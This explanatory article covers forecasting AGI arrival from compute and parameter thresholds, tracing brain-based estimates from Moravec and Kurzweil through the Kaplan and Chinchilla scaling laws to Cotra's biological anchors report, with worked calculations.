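# Forecasting when AGI will arrive from parameter and compute thresholds

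## How a scale threshold is turned into a date

Compute-based forecasting estimates when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. A forecaster chooses a scale, usually an amount of computation, at which AGI should become possible, and then works out when AI developers will have that much. The idea is older than today's AI systems. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil all held that a machine would need about as much computing power as the human brain to match human intelligence, as Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues recount in *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research institute Epoch AI. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020 built a detailed forecast on that comparison, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists later models that set their thresholds in the same way. The calculation fits on one line, and most of the disagreement between forecasters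 is about the numbers they put into it.

### The target

AGI means AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people, but forecasters define it differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the term for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, requires systems that can do most paid work, in many different fields, at least as well as people. The choice of definition can move the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey cited in the RAND study, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

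Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, a comparison Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2016. Modellers often measure it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A company could have AGI in its laboratory for years before society had transformative AI. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, though Sarma and colleagues caution that software spreads much faster. A compute threshold bears most directly on when a capability first exists, because training happens before anyone puts the system to work.

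### Counting scale

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by running examples through the network and correcting its errors. For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). NVIDIA's H100, a chip for AI training, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Large training runs reach only 30 to 50 per cent of a chip's peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute compiles its database of models. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore occupy between 6,000 and 11,000 H100s for a year. Runs of this size are realistic,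 as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

The thresholds in AGI forecasts mostly refer to training compute, the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model afterwards. Erdil and colleagues count training compute once, because a developer can copy the finished parameters to any number of machines, but count inference compute every time the model is used. Up to a point, a developer can substitute one for the other. A model that works on a problem for longer, or makes many attempts from which a checking program picks the best, can match a model trained with more compute. Erdil and colleagues estimate that each tenfold reduction in training compute requires 10 to 100 times more inference compute. In their example,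 a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and run with a hundred times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with 10^31. Most single techniques stop working beyond a hundredfold shift, so more inference cannot make up for a training run that is far too small.

For the networks behind language models, a simple approximation connects the quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

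Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the factor of 6 by counting operations. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much computation, adding another 4 FLOP. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP, or about 10^26.

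The rule counts a token each time it passes through the network. For models known as mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, Epoch AI counts only the active part. Kaplan and colleagues left out the tables that translate words into numbers and a text-length term that is small in most large models.

Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. To get from 10^26 to 10^35 FLOP, a developer could multiply parameters and tokens each by about 32,000, or keep the same 17 trillion tokens and multiply the parameters by a billion. A forecaster who starts from a parameter threshold therefore has to assume an amount of data to convert the threshold to FLOP.

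### Effective compute

Algorithms also improve, so the same number of FLOP yields more performance each year. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If algorithms have become four times as efficient since 2024, a run of 10^26 physical FLOP counts as 4 × 10^26 effective FLOP in 2024 terms.

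Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gave an early definition of effective compute. They compared the compute used to train the models of 2018 with the compute needed to scale up the models of 2012 until they performed as well. Between those years, the physical compute in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times as efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which makes algorithms about 2.8 times as efficient each year.

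Effective compute is harder to measure than physical compute because it requires choosing a test on which an old method and a new one count as equal. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it a relative metric for this reason. The gain from a new method may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore writes the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) FLOP to match what the old method achieves with C. A single figure for algorithmic progress may be wrong at scales other than the one it was measured at.

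Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual trends to get one growth rate. Compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. This gives 11.25, which they round down to 10, warning that the true rate could be well above or below that. The figure covers AI computing as a whole. For the largest training runs, they report that physical compute grows fourfold a year, and multiplying this by the threefold algorithmic progress gives twelvefold growth.

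### The waiting time

Let R be the compute that AGI requires, A the compute available for the largest training run today, and g the factor by which available compute grows each year. After t years a developer can use A × g^t. Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = log(R / A) / log(g)

The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the answer. In base 10, the numerator is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) still missing, and the denominator is the number that developers gain each year. R and A must be in the same units, so if R is in effective FLOP, A must be too, and g must include algorithmic progress.

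Suppose, for illustration, that AGI requires 10^35 effective FLOP and that the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses 10^26. Effective compute is measured relative to the end of 2026, so it equals physical compute at that date. Developers then need nine more orders of magnitude. At tenfold annual growth they gain one a year and reach the threshold in 9 years, at the end of 2035. At threefold growth they gain only 0.477 a year, the base-10 logarithm of 3, and reach it in 9 / 0.477, or about 19 years, in late 2045. Growth would be roughly threefold if training runs stopped getting larger and algorithms kept improving at the rate that Genewein and colleagues use.

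If AGI instead requires 10^36 FLOP, ten times the assumed threshold, the date slips by 1 year if compute grows tenfold a year and by about 2 if it grows threefold. A thousandfold error shifts the date by only 3 years at tenfold growth and a little over 6 at threefold. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure of the threshold and still give a fairly narrow range of dates. The growth rate is a bigger concern. Replacing tenfold growth with threefold adds almost ten years to the wait, about as much as raising the threshold by ten orders of magnitude while growth stays tenfold.

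An error in the starting point shifts the forecast date just as an error in the threshold does. Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute into three grades, with 90 per cent confidence that the true value lies within a factor of 3, 10 or 31. Its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is in the least certain grade because it relies on second-hand reports. An error of a factor of 31, about one and a half orders of magnitude, shifts the date by about 1.5 years if compute grows tenfold a year and by about 3 years if it grows threefold.

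The growth rate does not have to be constant. If it were tenfold a year for five years and threefold a year after that, developers would cover five orders of magnitude in the first five years and need another 8.4 years for the remaining four, or 13.4 years in all.

### Point forecasts, distributions and scenarios

A point forecast gives one date, such as the end of 2035 in the example. It hides how unsure the forecaster is about R.

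A forecaster can assign a probability to each of several thresholds and use the formula to convert each threshold into a date. The hypothetical forecaster in the table below still considers 10^35 FLOP the most likely requirement, but assigns some probability to thresholds a thousand times lower and higher, and some to the possibility that compute alone will never be enough.

| Effective FLOP required | Probability | Date at tenfold growth | Date at threefold growth |
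|---|---|---|---|
| 10^32 | 20% | end of 2032 | mid-2039 |
| 10^35 | 50% | end of 2035 | late 2045 |
| 10^38 | 20% | end of 2038 | early 2052 |
| no amount is enough | 10% | never | never |

At tenfold growth, this forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2032, 70 per cent by the end of 2035 and 90 per cent by the end of 2038. The forecaster can also put a distribution on the growth rate. If tenfold and threefold growth seem equally likely, the chance by the end of 2035 drops to 35 per cent, because at threefold growth developers reach none of the thresholds by then. Cotra's report used a probability distribution over several brain-based thresholds. *Forecasting*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, describes weighting whole forecasts from different methods in a similar way.

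A scenario describes one possible future, with or without a probability, and planners use it to test their plans. They could take the same 10^35 FLOP threshold and ask what they would do if developers reached it in 2035, if they reached it in 2045, or if governments banned training runs of that size. A scenario set in 2035 can look just like a point forecast, but the two fail in different ways. If AGI arrives in 2045, a forecaster who said 2035 was wrong, while a planner who prepared for 2035 may have lost only the time and money spent preparing.

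Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts to prepare, even while people disagree about how likely the forecasts are to come true. They point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. Users of *GATE* can enter their own figure for the compute that full automation requires and see when the model reaches it, or they can cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation and compare the results.

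### Assumptions

Sarma and colleagues say openly that their analysis assumes investment, scaling and improvement will continue, even if at varying rates. The method as a whole needs that assumption and several others:

- Forecasters can define the target well enough to recognise it when it arrives.
- Scale determines capability, so that a model with enough training compute will have the abilities in question whatever the details of its design.
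- Compute keeps growing at the assumed rate until developers reach the threshold, which means that they go on finding the money, chips and electricity for larger runs.
- Better algorithms convert into compute, so that a tenfold gain in efficiency does as much for capability as a tenfold larger training run.
- Data, experiments and time do not bind first: developers have enough training material, can run enough trials to learn how to build the larger model, and can finish training it within a tolerable number of months.
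- Policy does not intervene, whether through limits on training runs or through restrictions on chips that slow the growth of compute.

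## Brain speed and parameter counts as thresholds, 1988 to 2022

The first forecasters to use the human brain as a threshold estimated how many operations it performs each second and asked when a computer would be as fast. Around 2020, it also became popular to compare the number of parameters in a neural network with the number of synapses in the brain. Synapses are the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another.

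### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came to the subject through machine vision. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought it lacked computing power, which he could measure and extrapolate.

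His best-known estimate starts from the retina, because engineers had already written programs that did part of its work. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the steps:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points of an image, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second.
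3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons (nerve cells) and got 10^13. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, he wrote that a Cray 2, then among the world's fastest supercomputers, could match one retina, and that matching a whole brain would take ten thousand Cray 2s. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

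Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step, which Moravec (2000) called "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons leaves 1,000 per second for each. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. The estimate therefore assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. Moravec had such programs for the retina, but nobody had them for the parts of the brain that reason or use language.

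Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing speed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec thought that share plausible but had not measured it, so the comparison with Deep Blue adds little support for his estimate.

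### Why 2010 became 2040

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists Moravec as predicting in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. The two dates refer to different things, as the 2010 date was for hardware that only a large institution could afford. In *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. A ten-thousandfold fall in price takes 13.3 doublings of computing power per dollar, or 20 years at the 18-month doubling time that Moravec gave for the 1980s. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese profile of Moravec, says he forecast in 1988 that machines would overtake the brain in about 40 years, or around 2028.

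His earlier forecasts had assumed that someone would pay for a very large machine.

| Forecast made | Operations per second | Computer | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, built with an effort like the Apollo programme | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
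| 1988 | 10^13 | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |

No Apollo programme for AI followed. As computers became much cheaper, AI laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, so their computers stayed at about a million instructions a second until around 1990. By 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He no longer expected anyone to use one for AI, because it would tie up a $20 million machine to do what any person could do. He argued that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

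Raising the threshold from 10^13 to 10^14 mattered less. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about 3 years if computing power per dollar doubles every year and 5 years if it doubles every 18 months. The timing also suggests that the higher threshold wasn't the main reason. Elon University's archive of predictions lists a 1995 *Wired* article whose headline already gives 2040, three years before Moravec published the higher estimate.

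The rest of the delay comes from the time he allowed for building the robots. He expected them to retrace the evolution of animals as computers improved, starting with a lizard-like robot at 5 × 10^9 instructions a second, perhaps by 2010. A mouse-like generation would need 10^11, a monkey-like one 5 × 10^12 and a human-like one 10^14. If affordable hardware arrived in the 2020s, engineers would have a decade or two to use it before 2040.

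According to Huxiu, Moravec told an interviewer in 2026 that AI was broadly on the track he had predicted and would not take much longer. He admitted that he had made one serious misjudgement in expecting advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular functions. He had not foreseen that neural networks would learn their abilities from data.

### Kurzweil and Legg

In *The Singularity*, an Edge interview from the early 2000s, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil described a hundred trillion connections between neurons, all computing at once. He put the brain's total at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, or 200 for each connection, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about twenty years. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses 10^16 and gives 2023 as the year $1,000 would buy that much.

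Kurzweil's threshold was a hundred times Moravec's, yet both men expected affordable hardware in the 2020s. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, and Kurzweil assumed fast growth. In his appendix, the price of one brain's computation falls from $1,000 in 2023 to one cent in 2037, a tenfold drop every 2.8 years. He also thought that growth was speeding up, a pattern he called the law of accelerating returns. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that computer speed per unit of cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year at the time of writing.

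Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" in a passage quoted in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and acknowledged that this part of his forecast was more controversial. He gave 2029 as the date for a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation. That was six years after he expected a brain's worth of computing to cost $1,000.

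In about 2000, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also predicted that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. He published a probability distribution in December 2009, in a blog post called *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. His most likely year was 2025, his average was 2028, and he put 90 per cent of the probability between 2018 and 2036. The average was later because he gave some probability to the 2030s.

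*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* groups Legg with Moravec and Kurzweil as a forecaster who used the brain's operations per second. By 2009 he was also relying on other evidence, and AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* describes his forecast as based on progress in neuroscience and AI and the work remaining in each. He has kept to his date of 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives even odds of an agent by then that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects AI that covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional scientific and artistic work, three to six years later.

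### Running a brain and training one

A brain-speed threshold is the rate at which a computer must run to match a brain that has already learned what it knows. It does not include the computation needed to produce that knowledge in a machine, which for today's AI means training compute.

Training a language model can take far more computation than running it. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in 2020 after training it on 300 billion tokens. Running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. A computer with Moravec's 10^14 operations a second could therefore produce nearly 300 tokens a second, if memory did not slow it down. Training GPT-3 took about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP in total, which would take the same computer about 100 years.

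Moravec saw that training and use could happen on different machines. In his 1998 chapter he imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in a robot, that would process large training sets and copy the results into many robots. A factory machine 1,000 times as fast as his brain-equivalent computer could train GPT-3 in about 36 days. But he predicted when human-level robots would arrive from the price of the computer that would run them, and did not estimate how much training they would need. One of the interview questions in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) is whether he would now replace the retina extrapolation with an estimate of training compute, data or algorithmic efficiency. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report used training compute as the threshold.

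### Parameters as synapses

As language models grew, some commentators began to compare their parameter counts with the number of synapses in the brain. A parameter sets how strongly one part of a network influences another, much as the strength of a synapse affects how strongly one neuron influences another, and learning changes both. The human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which is about 570 to 5,700 times the number of parameters in GPT-3.

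Model size was growing so fast that the gap looked small. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 117 times as many 15 months later. At that rate, models would reach 10^14 parameters 20 months after GPT-3 and 10^15 parameters 27 months after it, both in 2022.

In August 2021, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* he understood from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. Feldman was promoting a computer cluster that Cerebras advertised as "brain-scale" and said could handle models with 120 trillion parameters. The 100 trillion figure spread on social media, often with a picture of a tiny dot for GPT-3 beside an enormous circle for GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the claim "complete bullshit" in an interview in January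 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4.

Even a correct figure would have been weak evidence about AGI. Nobody knows how many parameters it takes to do the work of one synapse. Moravec had used the same count of 100 trillion synapses to estimate the brain's memory, and simply assumed that each stored about one byte. A synapse count is also no guide to how much training data a network of that size needs. Two sets of experiments, in 2020 and 2022, produced very different estimates of that amount.

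### How large a model should be

In the 2020 paper that supplied the rule for training compute, Kaplan and colleagues also measured how performance changes with scale. They used loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, so a lower number is better. Loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute. With ample data, it followed

loss ≈ (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. Under this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters has 16 per cent less loss. The model's exact shape mattered little.

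They then concluded that a developer with a larger compute budget should make the model much larger and increase the data only slightly, with the best number of parameters growing as compute to the power of 0.73. With ten times as much compute, the developer should use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. With a thousand times as much, the developer should use about 155 times as many parameters and only 6.5 times as many tokens.

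Several developers built models this way. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had 530 billion, but both trained on about as many tokens as GPT-3. For a few years, parameter counts tracked training compute fairly well, because developers used most of their extra compute to train larger models. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their trends could not continue indefinitely. They estimated, with wide uncertainty, that at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the loss they predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss achievable with such slowly growing data.

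In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded instead that the best model size and the best amount of training data both grow roughly as the square root of compute. A thousand times more compute should therefore go to a model with about 32 times as many parameters, trained on about 32 times as many tokens. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute budget and varied the size of the model. Mid-sized models did best, because small ones had too few parameters and large ones used up the budget before they had trained on enough data.

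They tested the result by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget that DeepMind had used for Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data. The compute figures in the table come from the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
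| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 1 | 20 |
| Training compute | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Compute to process one token | 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.5% |

Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that helps explain why:

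loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is again the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. For Gopher, the limited number of parameters adds 0.05 and the limited data adds 0.25, for a total of 1.99. For Chinchilla, the additions are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 1.94. Gopher's developers had put much of their compute into a large number of parameters, although limited data added more to the loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants fit the experiments poorly and estimated new ones. With the new constants, Chinchilla still has the lower loss, at 1.97 against 2.00 for Gopher.

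Later work supports the 2022 rule. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and traced it to three technical details: how Kaplan and colleagues counted the last layer's compute, the length of the warm-up period at the start of training, and settings that they had not adjusted to each model's size. After correcting all three, Porian and colleagues got results that agreed closely with Hoffmann's rule.

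The correction greatly increases the compute needed to reach a threshold of 100 trillion parameters. A developer who scaled up from GPT-3 following Kaplan's advice would train a model of that size on about 3 trillion tokens, using 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need 2,000 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 600 times as much compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the extra compute delays the threshold by between four and five years.

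### Why parameter counts say less now

Hoffmann's rule gives the best model for a given training budget, but developers also pay to run the model afterwards. A small model costs less to run, so they often train one on far more data than is optimal under the rule. In 2024, Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 for each of its 8 billion parameters. It scored 66.6 per cent on MMLU, well above Gopher's score, although Gopher had 35 times as many parameters.

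Mixtures of experts further weakened the connection between parameter count and compute. In these networks, some layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to a few of them. A developer can therefore add experts with little increase in compute per token.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to 8 of 384 experts, so the model uses only about 32 billion parameters per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 32 billion parameters × 15.5 trillion tokens). Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. Training it on nearly the same number of tokens took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2 therefore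 has about two and a half times as many parameters as the Llama model but took roughly a thirteenth of the training compute.

A forecaster who sets a parameter threshold has to choose between counting all of a model's parameters and counting only the active ones, which are those it uses to process each token. Engineers showed in 2022 that they could reach the brain's synapse count in total parameters. *BaGuaLu* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated on a Chinese supercomputer that its software could train a mixture of experts with 174 trillion parameters, though this was a test of the computer system and produced no useful model of that size. Many capable models have become smaller in active parameters. *AI in 2025* (2025), an editorial published with an annual review of AI safety research, notes that open models were performing well with fewer than 50 billion active parameters, perhaps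 a sixth of what GPT-4 used.

The cost of running models also limits their size. According to the editorial *AI in 2025*, offering customers a model with about 4 trillion total parameters was not worthwhile that year, mainly because of the expense and the limits of the chips, and not because the scaling laws had broken down. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, which the editorial estimates took 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, after three months, presumably because it cost too much to run. The editorial also cites a forecast that shortages of fast memory, and of the capacity to package it with processors, would prevent developers using NVIDIA hardware from making the next big jump, to about 30 trillion parameters, until late 2028. Google's own chips might allow it in late 2026. These dates depend on how much chips can hold and what customers will pay, so they give little information about how large a model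 must be to reach AGI.

Outsiders often cannot check parameter counts. OpenAI announced GPT-3's size in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's in its 2023 technical report, along with the training compute and the details of the data, citing competition and safety. Moonshot and other companies that release their models' parameters for download reveal the number by doing so. For the leading closed models, forecasters have had to rely on leaks and on guesses based on prices and speed.

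## The biological anchors report of 2020

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) while she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. She asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. By a transformative model, she meant a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once people ran many copies of it. The methods of 2020 were that year's algorithms and network designs, plus two to five years of work to apply them. She released the report as a draft and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were still changing.

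Cotra used the common measure of a tenfold acceleration in growth, which would double the economy in about four years. To cause that acceleration, the model would have to take over a wide range of jobs or greatly speed up research into some other powerful technology. Cotra argued that in either case it would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does.

Her forecast estimates how much compute such a model requires and when a developer will be able to pay for it. In a guide to the report, Epoch AI gives several reasons for treating compute as the main constraint. Researchers proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades before computers were fast enough to make them competitive. Compute is also easier to measure than data or ideas. Epoch AI suggests reading the result as a soft upper bound on the arrival date, because training one giant model is an unusually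 brute-force way to build transformative AI and a cleverer method might get there sooner.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

Cotra took her figure for the brain's computing speed from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary at under 10 per cent.

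Carlsmith estimated how much computation is enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compared the problem to building a bridge when the only known example is an old brick one. Counting its bricks shows how many are sufficient, but a better design might need fewer.

He gave most weight to a method that counts the signals passing between neurons. On the estimates he found most plausible, each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought learning might fit within the same range because many of the processes involved are slow. He guessed that the brain's other kinds of signalling, such as local electric fields, would not add much.

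Carlsmith also revisited Moravec's retina-based estimate. Moravec's figure of 10^9 operations a second covers only the detection of edges and motion, while a real retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The brain is 1,000 to a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up by these factors gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain based on the neural networks, and 10^12 to 10^15 based on Moravec's figure. Carlsmith took the higher range as only weak evidence that his main estimate was too low, because the networks may use much more computation than the task requires.

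In 2020 a chip that could perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s cost about $10,000, so ten of them would have matched Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for $100,000. Carlsmith cautioned that this price covered only the hardware to run the software, not the cost of creating or training it.

Cotra used 10^15 FLOP/s as her central estimate of the brain's computation. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP/s, because the neural networks of 2020 might be less efficient than brains. She treated both numbers as the centres of wide probability distributions.

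### Horizon length

To get from the cost of running a model to the cost of training it, Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much information as a person handles in one second. People read three or four words a second, so three or four words of text count as one subjective second for a language model, however fast its hardware. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size, where K and α are constants estimated from earlier models.

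H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, so its horizon is about a second. If a model spends a subjective year on a research project and gets feedback only at the end, its horizon may be a year. Each data point then takes about 30 million times as much compute as for next-word prediction.

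Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered it plausible that the value was anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years. Her argument for a long horizon starts with how slowly neural networks learned. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players generally train for a few years. A transformative model would have to learn from less experience, so developers might need to train it in the skill of learning. Evolution produced that skill in animals over many generations, each lasting months or years, and it may take about as long as one generation to see which of two models learns better.

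She also gave reasons why a much shorter horizon might be enough:

- People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework.
- A developer can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together to make a long decision.
- Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.
- The long-term part of a task may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota system played very well with a horizon of about two.

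A model would probably learn some skills over seconds and others over months. Cotra imagined a training programme that devotes a fixed share of its data to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent. Nobody knew what the share would be, and differing intuitions about it explained much of the disagreement among the people she had talked to.

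Cotra divided the possible horizon lengths into three ranges and made each one an anchor. The short horizon runs from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, the medium horizon from 1,000 seconds to about 12 days, and the long horizon from about 12 days to 32 years. Within each range she spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude, which gives medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year.

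### The medium-horizon anchor worked through

The calculation for the medium horizon, using Cotra's central values, runs as follows:

1. **Speed.** The model uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.
2. **Size.** Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. A model working at human speed would do so 0.1 to 10 times a second, judging by how fast people talk, read and react. Each parameter therefore accounts for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP a second, which implies 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra's central value is 3 × 10^14.
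3. **Data.** With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 data points, or about 6.5 × 10^14. That is roughly two for each parameter.
4. **Horizon.** Each data point takes 8.8 subjective hours, or about 32,000 seconds.
5. **Total.** 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14 is about 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

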